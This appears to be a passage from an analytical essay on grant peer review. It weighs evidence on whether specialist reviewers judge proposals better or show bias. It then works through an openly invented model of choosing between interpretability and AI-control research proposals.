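The obvious remedy is to assign reviewers at random. Franzoni (2025) registered a trial that does this in biomedicine, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*. The organisers look for scientists who are at least minimally competent to judge the proposals, and whose expertise closely matches at least one proposal and distantly matches at least one other. They then randomly assign each scientist to the close or the distant group and give them a randomly chosen proposal from their matches of that kind.

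The reviewers predict what the project will achieve, including publications, citations, press and policy mentions, and clinical collaborations. The main measure is the difference between their predictions and the actual results. Franzoni also plans to test whether groups of reviewers predict better than individuals, which is relevant to whether averaging helps.

The plan calls for at least 490 reviews and ideally twice as many. By her calculation, 490 is enough to detect a difference of 0.1 in the size of the errors, a little over a third of a standard deviation. A smaller advantage could go unnoticed. The trial also compares better-matched with worse-matched scientists in the same field, so it cannot show how complete outsiders would do. Because reviewers make forecasts instead of recommending who gets money, the trial is better suited to measuring the information advantage than any bias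 from having a stake in the decision.

The reviews were due to run from 15 December 2025 to 31 January 2026. In February, Franzoni and Stanaj (2026) gave mid-March as the end date in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* and invited other researchers to guess the results. They do not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

Close reviewers may not predict results better at other funders. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined forecasts of the results of 100 social science projects. Academics were more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field did not improve their accuracy. People who were more confident in their forecasts were, if anything, less accurate. Predicting how productive a grant will be is a different task from predicting the result of a defined experiment, and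 knowing which laboratories can deliver and which ideas other people will want to use may help with it. Still, the finding is a reason to wait for the trial before treating the Novo Nordisk estimates as causal.

### Japanese economists and their colleagues

Onishi and Owan (2022), in *Information Advantage or Bias Related to Social Ties*, could separate a shared subject from a personal connection. They studied economics applications to KAKENHI, Japan's largest research grant scheme, from 2005 to 2016. Their main analysis covers 52,591 pairings of 4,593 applicants with 577 reviewers.

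Three to six reviewers separately score each application from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. Each reviewer must give 10% of applications a 5, 20% a 4, 40% a 3 and so on. The average reviewer scores 45 applications in about 40 days over the New Year. The panels cover broad areas, so a macroeconomist may have to score proposals on game theory. Reviewers from the applicant's department are not automatically treated as having a conflict of interest, and only about a third of them declined to review.

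Onishi and Owan counted a reviewer and an applicant as sharing a field if both had mostly presented or discussed papers in the same category at Japanese Economic Association meetings. They compared different reviewers' scores for the same application, which holds the proposal's quality constant. Reviewers in the applicant's field gave scores only 0.03 points higher than the others, while department colleagues gave scores 0.37 points higher.

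Either group might have scored generously because they were better informed. Onishi and Owan tested this by using each reviewer's score, together with the average score from the other reviewers, to predict the applicant's publications and citations over the next five years. If a close reviewer is better informed, their score should count for more in the prediction and the others' average for less. If the reviewer is favouring the applicant, the reverse should happen.

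Each extra point from a reviewer with no tie to the applicant was associated with about 6% more publications and citations combined. An extra point from a reviewer in the same field was associated with about 15% more, and that reviewer's score had more weight in the prediction than the average of all the others. An extra point from a department colleague predicted nothing. Reviewers from the same university but a different department gave quite informative scores, perhaps because they had heard about the applicant's work but had less to gain from the grant.

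The same-field advantage was clearest among applicants who won funding and close to zero among those who did not. Among winners, it was larger for associate professors and more junior researchers than for full professors. Li's estimates for newcomers were too imprecise to draw much from, so this result is useful evidence that specialists can help judge people with short track records.

Onishi and Owan also calculated that if every department colleague had stepped aside, 18 of the 206 successful applicants with a colleague among their reviewers would have lost their grants to someone else. They recommend requiring colleagues to withdraw, though they expect little effect on overall research output because the rule would affect so few applications. They propose no such rule for reviewers who merely share the applicant's field.

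For past collaborators the results are unclear. There were only 89 such pairings, and the reviewer declined in 43 of them.

Many applicants had never presented at the association's meetings, so Onishi and Owan had no field for them and counted them as unmatched. The estimates were similar when they left these people out. They also measured outcomes by everything an applicant published, not just the papers that came from the proposal, so same-field reviewers' advantage may have been in judging the person rather than the project. The results may not carry over to other disciplines.

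### Matching reviewers at machine-learning conferences

Large machine-learning conferences use software to match thousands of papers to reviewers, based on text similarity, subject areas and reviewers' "bids" for the papers they want to review. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether better matches gave better reviews at a 2021 workshop with 95 papers and at AAAI 2022, a major AI conference with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers.

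The organisers had added some randomness to the matching to stop reviewers from arranging to approve each other's papers. At AAAI, no reviewer had more than a 52% chance of getting any given paper. Saveski and colleagues used this randomness to estimate how other matching rules would have performed. If a pairing had a 25% chance under the actual rule and a 50% chance under another, they counted its review twice when estimating results for the other rule. For pairings that could not have happened under the actual rule, they calculated a range of possible results from similar pairings.

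Saveski and colleagues found that reviewers rated their own expertise and confidence more highly when text similarity was given more weight, and that the randomness did little harm. They used these ratings to measure review quality and did not test whether the reviewers judged the papers more accurately. DellaVigna and Vivalt's result on confidence is a reason not to assume greater accuracy.

Their work is more useful as a check on the kind of measure used in the Novo Nordisk study. They compared pairs of reviews in which one reviewer matched better on at least one measure and no worse on the others. In about three-quarters of these pairs, the better-matched reviewer claimed at least as much expertise as the other. Automatic matching therefore tends to find people who think they know the subject, though it makes many mistakes.

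### How large is the information advantage?

The estimates from the three funders are easier to compare as ratios, because the studies use different scores and outcomes. In Li's data, panels were 1.5 to just over 2 times as responsive to quality when the reviewer who knew the applicant's work was a permanent member. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the scores of a reviewer one standard deviation closer than average were about 1.7 times as informative about citations. In Japan, the scores of same-field reviewers were about 2.5 times as informative as those of reviewers with no tie. The studies cover different countries, subjects and definitions of closeness, yet they all found an advantage for close reviewers, and it was roughly the same size in each.

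The studies also agree that close reviewers are somewhat more generous on average, although a randomized experiment found the opposite. They differ on how much distant reviewers know. Franzoni and colleagues' main comparison suggests that distant reviewers' scores are uninformative, but in Japan the scores of reviewers with no tie to the applicant modestly predicted results.

The advantage is small in absolute terms, though. In the Japanese data, an extra point from a same-field reviewer predicted about as much additional output as a 10% longer publication record. Most of what anyone could predict about an applicant's next five years was already evident from their publication list, which a distant reviewer can read as well as a close one.

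## Do close reviewers always favour their own field?

At NIH and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, where officials assigned proposals to reviewers, close reviewers tended to favour proposals in their own area. When Boudreau and colleagues ran a grant competition that assigned proposals to reviewers at random, close reviewers gave lower scores than distant ones.

### A grant competition with random reviewers

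A US medical school held the competition because it wanted new research on a disease of the hormone system. At the researchers' suggestion, the school first asked only for ideas. It received 150 proposals, each about six pages long and by a single author, and almost half came from inside the university. The 12 best won $2,500 each and became the basis for a second call, which offered $1 million in seed grants.

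The reviewers were 142 members of the school's faculty, who had published an average of 101 papers each. About a third had worked on the disease, another third had only written a paper with someone who had, and the rest had no link to it. Each scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on patients, care or research, giving 2,130 scores in total, or about 14 per proposal. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it, and applicants did not know who the reviewers were.

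Random assignment meant that close reviewers could not have received worse proposals than distant ones. The researchers could also compare different people's scores for the same proposal, so they did not need an outcome measure.

Reviewers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. The researchers then ranked all 2,130 pairings of reviewer and proposal by how much the proposal's subject keywords overlapped with the reviewer's own papers. Scores rose steadily as the overlap shrank, and the pairings with the least overlap scored about 1.1 points higher than those with the most, or 0.86 points higher after an adjustment for how generous each reviewer was. The average score was 5.7, with a standard deviation of 2.6.

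This does not show that the specialists were too harsh, since the distant reviewers may have been too easy to please.

The gap still matters to applicants. If the school had ranked proposals by the closest reviewer's score instead of the average score, the typical proposal would have moved 32 places out of 150. Some of that movement is noise, because one person's opinion is less stable than the average of 14. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average. The researchers tried to remove the noise by correcting for each reviewer's generosity and for distance. Among the best proposals, the specialists' ranking then differed even more from the group's, which the researchers take as a sign that specialists noticed differences that others missed. They had no later results to check this against.

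### The penalty on novel proposals

The same reviewers also marked down novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in any of 21 million earlier biomedical papers. Unlike closeness, this measure is the same for every reviewer, so a novel proposal can still be on a reviewer's own subject.

After adjustment for the applicant's record, the topic and the format, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. In the same set of scores, the gap between the closest and most distant reviewers was about 1.5 points. In an earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) found that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's rank by about 7 places out of 150. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted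 for most of the penalty. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

The evidence for the novelty penalty is weaker than the evidence on closeness, because nobody can assign novelty at random. The researchers had the information they needed for only 689 scores, or about 50 proposals at 14 scores each. Without adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points and could easily have been zero. It grew as they added adjustments, including one for each topic keyword. They argue that the adjustments removed misleading differences between proposals, which may be right, but that is a lot of adjusting for so few proposals. They also accept that novel proposals might be worse on average.

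Their explanation is that experts judge an unfamiliar idea by extending what they already know, and that this knowledge works badly outside the area where they acquired it. According to the 2012 version, fear that the work was impractical could account for less than half of the penalty.

### Did specialists see flaws or rivals?

Boudreau and colleagues attribute the specialists' lower scores to what their expertise lets them see. Applicants put a project's merits on the first page, where any scientist can appreciate them, but problems such as the unmentioned alternatives in the brain-injury proposal are harder to find. If specialists see a few more merits and many more flaws than other reviewers do, they will give lower scores without any ill will.

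The less charitable explanation is rivalry, which applicants do worry about. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1985 survey of applicants to the US National Cancer Institute. Nearly 40% thought an old boys' network ran the institute's peer review, and more than 30% thought reviewers stole applicants' ideas. The paper also cites an experiment by Stefano Balietti and colleagues (2016), in which people reviewed one another's creative work and gave more self-serving reviews when competition increased.

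Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs of rivalry in four ways. If reviewers were protecting their own work, they should have been especially hard on the closest proposals, but scores fell gradually as proposals got closer. They should also have been hardest on proposals that were both close and novel, but no such pattern appeared. Some reviewers are presumably more competitive than others, yet almost all were harsher on closer work. The estimated effect had a mean of 1.48 points and a standard deviation of 0.61 across reviewers, so if it is normally distributed, about 99 in 100 reviewers would show it. Finally, senior and junior reviewers behaved alike, as did men and women.

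These tests make rivalry less likely but don't rule it out. Competition between laboratories could grow gradually as their subjects converge, and scores would then change gradually too. The estimate for close and novel proposals was imprecise (−0.38 points, with a standard error of 1.06), so a large effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The reviewers also had little reason to act as rivals, because the prizes were small and each reviewer gave only one score in 14. A competition for a five-year grant might bring out more rivalry.

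### Reviewers who knew the applicant's name

Most funders do not hide applicants' names, and a reviewer who knows the applicant might be kinder. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) tested this with records from a biomedical programme that received 725 applications, with a median budget of $1.4 million. The American Institute of Biological Sciences organised the reviews between 2009 and 2012. Two reviewers scored each application without discussing it with each other, and both knew who had applied.

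Reviewers rated both the application's merit and their own expertise from 1 (best) to 5. An expertise rating of 1 meant that the application was in the reviewer's specific area of active research, and 3 meant that it was related but outside their general area.

Reviewers who rated themselves more expert gave worse scores. A one-standard-deviation difference in expertise went with a 0.15-point difference in the merit score. Gallo and colleagues emphasise the 0.84-point difference across the full range of expertise, but few reviewers were near the bottom of that range. Nine in ten rated their expertise at 2 or better, and the expected difference between a 1 and a 2 is about 0.28 points.

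The pattern was weakest among established scientists. In the researchers' final model, one standard deviation more expertise made the score about 0.09 points worse when reviewer and applicant were both senior, and about 0.40 points worse when both were junior. Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers forgive some of the flaws they notice because they give more weight to an applicant's record or know more of the people involved. That would explain why Boudreau and colleagues, who hid the names, found no difference by seniority.

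This study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiment. Most reviewers read only one application, so the researchers could not check whether the same person was stricter on closer work. Strict people may also tend to rate themselves as experts, or finding a serious flaw may make a reviewer feel more expert.

The results also give some reason to doubt that specialists see flaws that are really there. If they did, two specialists should agree more often than two less expert reviewers. Gallo and colleagues set a score of 2 as a hypothetical funding line. Among the best 15% of applications, the more expert pairs agreed on whether to fund 33% of the time and the less expert pairs 35%. The more expert pairs' scores were also slightly further apart. Specialists may each have noticed different real flaws, or they may have disagreed about what counts as a flaw.

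At least one attempt to find the same effect came up nearly empty. According to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020), experts and people with little knowledge of the subject gave almost the same spread of grades. The data hinted at harsher experts, but the sample had only about a sixth as many reviewers as Gallo's and the difference was marginal. ("Distributed" review means that the applicants score one another's proposals.)

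### Reviewers who are close to the authors

Teplitskiy and colleagues measured a different sort of closeness and found that it made reviewers more favourable. They studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, not whether it is important, and has no limit on how many papers it publishes. The reviewers could see the authors' names.

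The researchers built a network of 1.8 million scientists linked by joint papers. They counted a reviewer as one step from a manuscript if the reviewer had ever published with one of its authors, two steps if the reviewer and an author shared a co-author, and three or more steps otherwise. They converted recommendations to numbers, from 1 for "reject" to 4 for "accept".

In first-round reviews of the same manuscript, co-authors gave scores 0.42 points higher than the most distant reviewers. The difference was 0.23 points in a regression that also adjusted for the reviewer's prominence and used all the pairings. Scores rose by about 0.11 points on average with each step closer. The gap is clearest in outright rejections, which the researchers estimate a co-author would recommend 7.1% of the time and a distant reviewer 20.4%.

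Comparing reviews of the same manuscript was important because editors tended to send better manuscripts to closer reviewers. Without that comparison, each step seemed to have almost twice the effect.

Teplitskiy and colleagues doubt that personal favours fully explain why close reviewers give better scores. Reviewers had little to gain from favours in a journal that accepts about 70% of submissions. Co-authors of co-authors have even less reason to do the authors a favour than co-authors do, yet their scores were still 0.09 points more favourable than those of the most distant group. This gap was statistically indistinguishable from the gap between co-authors and co-authors of co-authors. The researchers argue that scientists who work together tend to share a school of thought, meaning a set of views about which methods and assumptions produce sound results. For instance, neuroscientists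 disagree about how far findings in mice apply to people. A reviewer who thinks they apply will judge a paper valid when another reviewer considers its conclusion unjustified.

This is plausible, but some of the apparent effect of closeness may come from authors choosing sympathetic acquaintances as reviewers. In those years the journal let authors suggest reviewers, and they had suggested more than half of the co-authors who reviewed their manuscripts. Authors presumably name people they expect to be friendly, and the regressions do not adjust for whether the author had suggested the reviewer. As in the medical-school experiment, the researchers also had no measure of true quality, so they could not tell whether close reviewers were too kind or distant ones too harsh.

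### Why specialists might overrate their subject

Even a reviewer with no friends in the field and nothing to gain may sincerely overrate it. Teplitskiy and colleagues quote a funding panellist from the sociologist Michèle Lamont's 2009 book on academic judgement who liked a project on food and worried about why. The panellist told Lamont that "excellence is in some ways ... what looks most like you."

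*The Quality of Expertise* (Van Wesep, 2016) gives a more systematic reason to expect such optimism. People choose to research a question because they believe the work will be fruitful. Even if scientists' beliefs are right on average, those who choose a given question will be the ones who overrate it.

Suppose a question is really worth 5 points, and 100 young scientists each guess its value. Their guesses are off by up to 2 points in either direction, with all errors equally likely, so the average guess is correct. If only those who guess above 6 take up the question, about 25 of them will, and their average guess will be 6.5. Everyone in the field will then overrate the question, even though nobody was biased to begin with.

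Some researchers will learn from experience that their question is worth less than they thought. But they are also the most likely to move to another subject, so those who stay to review proposals may still be too optimistic. Averaging the remaining reviewers' opinions would not remove this error, because they share it.

Van Wesep's argument is about how researchers see their own work, so it applies to reviewing only if someone who overrates a question also overrates other people's proposals on it, which seems likely. The bias should then appear mostly in judgements of importance rather than feasibility. The medical-school experiment is therefore hard to explain with this argument, because reviewers there scored impact and the specialists still gave lower scores. If the specialists were too optimistic about their subject, something else outweighed that optimism.

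### Why do the studies disagree?

Differences in what the studies measured, and in the reviewers' situation, could account for much of the conflict. Li's NIH study is included here for comparison:

| Study | Did reviewers know the applicant? | How the study measured closeness | Whose judgement | What reviewers stood to gain | Close reviewers were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | No | Shared subject keywords | Individual | Little | Harsher |
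| Gallo and colleagues | Yes | Self-rated expertise | Individual | Little | Harsher |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Yes | Joint papers | Individual | Little | Kinder |
| Li | Yes | Reviewer had cited the applicant | Panel | More, as panels' rankings directed the money | Kinder |

Hiding applicants' names cannot fully explain why reviewers were harsher on work closer to their own, because Gallo and colleagues' reviewers knew who had applied and were still harsher. Hiding names also doesn't stop reviewers from favouring a subject, since the proposal reveals it. It does stop them from favouring a person, which may be why reviewers' seniority made a difference only in the study where they knew the names.

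The measure of closeness probably matters more. Keywords and self-rated expertise identify people who know the subject, whatever they think of the applicant. Joint papers identify people who chose to work together. Citations fall in between, since people mostly cite work they find useful. Li's measure was reviewers citing applicants, but Boudreau and colleagues describe it as applicants citing reviewers, which would make her result look like a reward for flattery. So two of the studies selected for some degree of approval, and both found that close reviewers were more favourable.

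The Japanese economics data fit this explanation, since reviewers clearly favoured department colleagues but hardly favoured their own field. The Novo Nordisk data do not fit it, because close reviewers were too positive about the proposals they rated highest, even though text similarity was unrelated to approval.

The reviewers' incentives may explain that exception. Members of a foundation's committee, like members of an NIH panel, score many proposals that compete for the same money, so a high score for one subject helps it against the others. Most of the reviewers in Gallo and colleagues' study read a single application, to a programme with no announced budget limit, so they had little to gain from favouring their own subject. But the *PLOS ONE* reviewers had even less to gain and still favoured people close to them, so a stake in the money can't be necessary for favouritism.

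Panel discussion may also turn harsh individual scores into favourable decisions. A specialist who gives a proposal a 6 when everyone else gives it a 7 may be the only person in the room who can answer a colleague's objection to it. Li could not tell whether her close reviewers had started out strict. The Novo Nordisk reviewers, however, gave their scores before the committee met, so specialists can be generous without any discussion.

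The quality of the proposals could matter too. If specialists are better at finding flaws, they will seem harshest on the proposals with the most flaws. The medical school asked for six-page descriptions of ideas, many from junior researchers, whereas NIH applicants were mostly established scientists with preliminary results. Li's finding that close reviewers helped strong applications but not weak ones is consistent with this.

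Specialists seem to be somewhat strict when they share only a subject with the applicant and have little to gain, and kinder when they also share a network with the applicant or help to divide money between subjects. This explanation is post hoc, and the studies differ in several ways at once. Testing it would take an experiment that changed one condition at a time, for example by showing the applicant's name to only half of the reviewers.

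### Predicting a particular reviewer

A funder can predict very little about how a given close reviewer will score a given proposal, because the effects of closeness in the three studies of individual reviewers are similarly small. A one-standard-deviation increase in closeness lowered the score by about 0.10 standard deviations in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment and by 0.15 in Gallo and colleagues' data, and raised it by about 0.08 at *PLOS ONE*.

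These effects are small compared with the other reasons reviewers differ. In the medical-school experiment, the proposal explained only 26% of the variation in scores. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, the closest possible reviewer would score a proposal lower than the most distant possible reviewer only a little over 60% of the time. By the same calculation, a co-author would score a *PLOS ONE* manuscript higher than a distant reviewer would about 60% of the time. For less extreme pairs, the odds are closer to even.

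Some reviewers score generously and others strictly, whatever they read. In the medical-school experiment, this difference accounted for 19% of the variation in scores. A funder with enough of a reviewer's past scores can correct for how generous or strict that reviewer is.

Past scores are less useful for predicting when a reviewer will disagree with colleagues about a particular proposal. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and measured how far each score was from the average for that application. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in this distance, and more than half of the variation remained unexplained. Hand-picked specialists disagreed with one another slightly more than ordinary panel members did, although the researchers had expected them to agree more.

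The most useful clue to a reviewer's bias is their relationship to the applicant. A reviewer who has published with the applicant, or with the applicant's co-authors, will probably favour them. One who knows the subject but not the applicant is more likely to be strict, particularly if both reviewer and applicant are early in their careers. The reviewer's school of thought may matter more than either, but none of these studies measured it directly.

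A funder that compares proposals from different fields also has to consider how each field uses the scoring scale. According to *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026), groups of reviewers who mostly assess work in their shared area can develop their own way of using the scale, so the same score may not mean the same thing in two areas of machine learning. If the specialists in one field are all a point stricter than those in another, applicants in the stricter field will lose out in a joint ranking, even if no reviewer has treated anyone unfairly within their own field.

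## When does excluding close reviewers lead to worse decisions?

The studies of individual reviewers disagree about whether close reviewers are too kind or too harsh, and none compared a panel with specialists to one without. A small model can still help a funder decide by showing how biased a well-informed reviewer can be before they are no better than a neutral one who knows less. All the numbers in the model are invented.

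### A choice between two proposals

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two proposals, one from the interpretability camp and one from the AI control camp. Their true quality differs by 1 point, and either is equally likely to be the better one. The funder asks one reviewer to score both and pays for the proposal with the higher score. Each score is:

score = true quality + b (if the proposal comes from the reviewer's own camp) + random error

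The reviewer could be an *insider*, a close reviewer who belongs to one of the two camps, or an *outsider*, a distant reviewer who belongs to neither. The outsider is unbiased, but her scoring errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The insider's errors have a standard deviation of only 0.7, but she adds b points to the score of her own camp's proposal. All errors follow a bell curve and are independent between the two proposals.

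Only the gap between her two scores matters, and both errors affect it. The errors are independent, so their variances add, and the error in the gap has a variance of 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 and a standard deviation of about 0.99.

If her own camp has the better proposal, the bias helps her to the right answer. The gap she sees is 1 + b plus the combined error, and she chooses correctly with probability Φ((1 + b)/(0.7√2)). Here Φ(x) is the chance that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. If the other camp has the better proposal, the bias works against it, and she chooses correctly with probability Φ((1 − b)/(0.7√2)). Each case is equally likely, so her overall accuracy is the average:

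½ × [Φ((1 − b)/(0.7√2)) + Φ((1 + b)/(0.7√2))]

For the outsider, b is 0 and 1.5 replaces 0.7, which gives Φ(0.47), or 68%.

| Reviewer | Picks the better proposal | When own camp's is better | When other camp's is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 68% | – | – |
| Insider, b = 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Insider, b = 0.5 | 81% | 94% | 69% |
| Insider, b = 1 | 74% | 98% | 50% |
| Insider, b = 1.5 | 65% | 99% | 31% |

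The insider and the outsider are equally accurate when the bias b is about 1.3, so a funder who replaces the insider with the outsider will make worse decisions if b is smaller and better decisions if it is larger.

### How far the break-even moves

The break-even depends on how much more the insider knows. It would fall to about 0.9 if the outsider's errors were only 1.5 times as large as the insider's, and rise to about 1.5 if they were 2.5 times as large. Close reviewers' judgements at NIH, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Japanese funder were roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as informative as other people's, but that isn't a ratio of errors, so it gives only a rough idea of the break-even.

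The distance between the two proposals matters less. The break-even is about 1.25 if they differ by half a point and 1.6 if they differ by 2 points.

The result also depends on how often the insider's camp has the better proposal. With a bias of 1, she makes better decisions than the outsider if her camp has the better proposal at least 38% of the time. If her camp is in decline and rarely has the better proposal, the outsider makes better decisions, even though the insider understands her camp's proposals best.

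The bias can also be negative, as in the medical-school experiment, where close reviewers gave lower scores. A bias of −1 gives the same overall accuracy as a bias of 1, because it only swaps the two terms in the formula. But it now hurts the insider's own camp, whose proposal wins only half the time when it is the better one. A funder who worries only about favouritism would miss this.

### Average accuracy and fairness to the other camp

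With a bias of 1, the insider is right more often than the outsider overall, but only half the time when the other camp has the better proposal. Her camp wins 74% of the contests, although it has the better proposal in only half of them. Applicants from the other camp would prefer the outsider, who picks their proposal 68% of the time when it is better.

The insider treats the other camp as well as the outsider does when (1 − b)/0.7 equals 1/1.5, which gives a bias b of about 0.53. For any bias between about 0.53 and 1.3, the insider makes better decisions on average but treats the other camp worse than a poorly informed neutral reviewer would, so a funder has to choose between average accuracy and fairness to the other camp.

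If the funder picks a new insider for each round and alternates between the camps, average accuracy stays at 74% and neither camp loses out over time. Each applicant still faces a biased reviewer, but the bias favours them as often as it hurts them. This works only if the funder knows which camp each reviewer belongs to and each camp has enough willing reviewers. If the same well-known insider reviews every round, the bias hurts the same camp every time.

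### When all the applicants share a camp

If both proposals come from the insider's camp, she adds b to each, so the gap between them doesn't change and she is right 84% of the time however large b is. Her bias does no harm here, and the funder would lose a lot by excluding her.

This is true only when the funder has a fixed budget for that camp and wants to rank its proposals. The bias matters if the funder pays for everything above a fixed score, as in the earlier example of proposals worth 8 and 6, or uses her scores to decide how much money the camp should get. A funder could therefore use insiders to rank proposals within each camp and ask someone else to divide the budget between camps, though whoever does that will need to know what the camps' work is worth.

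### What averaging removes

Most funders ask several reviewers and average their scores, which reduces random error. Averaging the scores of three outsiders instead of using one cuts the error from 1.5 to 1.5/√3, or about 0.87, and raises the chance of picking the better proposal from 68% to 79%.

Using three insiders from the same camp instead of one raises accuracy only from 74% to 75%, because all three share the same bias of 1. When the other camp has the better proposal, three such insiders, or even a hundred, would still choose it only half the time.

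With a bias of 1.5, three insiders do worse than one, at 60% instead of 65%. A single insider's random errors sometimes outweigh her bias, and averaging makes this rarer. With a bias of 0.5, three insiders reach 90%. Averaging insiders from the same camp therefore helps a lot if their shared bias is smaller than the real difference between the proposals, and makes decisions worse if it is larger.

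Outsiders can share errors too, for instance if they all overrate proposals that sound like the AI research in the news. If any two outsiders' errors had a correlation of 0.5, three of them together would be right only 72% of the time, slightly less often than a single insider with a bias of 1.

Economic forecasting is a real example of shared errors. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied forecasts from 1968 to 2023 in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which in recent decades has had about 40 participants. They drew random groups of different sizes and averaged each group's forecasts. As the groups grew, the average squared error fell to about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60% for inflation, then stopped falling. Most of the reduction came with the first five to ten people.

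If any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ, the squared error of an average of k people is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times that of one person. Adding people shrinks only the second term. Five people deliver 80% of the possible improvement whatever the correlation, because 1/k has fallen from 1 to 0.2. Economists' errors are presumably correlated because the same events surprise all of them, whereas members of a camp would share errors because they believe the same theory.

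A funder can get around this limit by choosing reviewers who make different mistakes. *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, an early draft by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues on how reviewers respond to one another's scores, gives a formula for the highest correlation a very large group's average estimate can have with the truth. It is the average correlation between one person's estimate and the truth, divided by the square root of the average correlation between two people's estimates. If reviewers' scores correlate at 0.5 with true quality and at 0.5 with one another, the group's average can reach a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. If equally accurate reviewers' scores correlate at only 0.3 with one another, the average can reach 0.91.

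In *Forecaster Diversity and the Benefits of Combining Forecasts*, Batchelor and Dua (1995) studied a panel of US economists with different theories and techniques. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues, averages of forecasts across schools of thought consistently beat averages of forecasts from economists with similar backgrounds.

### Reviewers from opposing camps

In the model, the best panel is two insiders with equal biases, one from each camp. One adds b to the interpretability proposal and the other adds b to the control proposal, so the biases cancel and only the small random errors remain. Together they are right 92% of the time, and neither camp has an advantage.

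| Panel (insiders have a bias of 1) | Picks the better proposal |
|---|---|
| One outsider | 68% |
| One insider | 74% |
| Three insiders from one camp | 75% |
| One insider and one outsider | 78% |
| Three outsiders | 79% |
| Two opposing insiders who can't judge each other's field well | 80% |
| Two opposing insiders | 92% |

The biases do not have to match exactly. If one insider has a bias of 1 and the other a bias of 0.5, they are still right 91% of the time.

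It matters much more that each insider can judge the other camp's work. If each has an error of 0.7 on her own camp's proposal but 1.5 on the other's, the same as an outsider, their accuracy falls to 80%, about the same as that of three outsiders. Under the same assumption, a single insider with a bias of 1 is right only 69% of the time, barely better than one outsider. The large gains in the model therefore depend on insiders understanding the work they disagree with. An interpretability researcher can probably judge whether a control researcher's monitoring experiment is sound, but might be a poor judge of a theorem about goal-directed agents.

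Two opposing insiders can also be unfair to a third camp, since each favours her own. If a third camp's proposal is 1 point better than one from a camp with a reviewer on the panel, it wins 76% of the time instead of 92%. This is still better than it would do with one outsider, but balancing the two largest camps does not make a panel neutral.

### Do reviewers discount a close reviewer's praise?

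So far the funder has taken every score at face value. If the other panel members knew the size of the insider's bias, they could subtract it from her scores and get her full 84% accuracy. In Li's model of committee advice, members ignore a specialist altogether once her bias passes a threshold, but they could also discount her praise a little instead.

It is hard to observe whether they do so, since panels meet in private. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) came closest in *Conservatism Gets Funded*, with two experiments in medical grant competitions that involved 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. Each reviewer scored a proposal, then saw a range of invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could change their own score. The researchers also randomly varied the field these supposed reviewers came from. In the first competition, they were described as either data scientists or scientists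 whose subject keywords resembled the reviewer's own. In the second, they were described as experts on either the disease or the microbiome (the microbes that live in the body).

The other reviewers' field made no measurable difference to how reviewers changed their scores. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues report in *Social Influence among Experts* that reviewers in the first competition changed their scores 48.1% of the time when the other reviewers came from their own discipline and 46.1% when they came from another. With 393 reviews, the true difference could plausibly range from about 12 percentage points higher for their own discipline to 8 points higher for another. Across both competitions, the other reviewers' field changed the average movement in scores by about 0.04 score points.

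The combined figure is weak evidence, though, because a reviewer who distrusted people from another field would move less towards their scores, whether low or high, and the two effects would largely cancel out in the average. The share of reviewers who changed their scores is a better test. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts*, an earlier paper on both competitions, also reports no measurable effect of intellectual similarity.

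Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest several reasons why the first result might be misleading. Reviewers may have ignored the description of the other reviewers or found it odd, and the researchers may have put some reviewers in the wrong discipline. Reviewers might also trust their own discipline more but see that a person from another discipline is less likely to have made the same mistake as they did, and these two tendencies could have cancelled each other out.

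More importantly for the model, the experiments varied how close the other reviewers were to the person reading their scores, not how close they were to the applicant. A panel member who hears an interpretability researcher praise an interpretability proposal has a specific reason to be sceptical, and nobody in these experiments had such a reason. The results show that reviewers pay little attention to a colleague's field in general. This makes it a little less likely that they would allow for a colleague favouring their own camp, but the experiments did not test that directly.

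Some evidence suggests that panels defer to specialists instead of discounting them. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite Michèle Lamont's observations of funding panels, where members tended to defer to the relevant expert when a proposal clearly belonged to one discipline. A few reviewers in the second experiment gave similar reasons for changing their scores. One wrote, "Changed score because this is not an area I know." If this is typical, an insider's bias reaches the final decision with little correction, and may even count for more than one vote.

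### Criticism, status and independent scores

A close reviewer's criticism may also have more effect than her praise. Lane and colleagues found that reviewers lowered their scores by 0.76 points on average after seeing lower ones, but raised them by only 0.45 after seeing higher ones. They argue that sharing scores makes panels more conservative.

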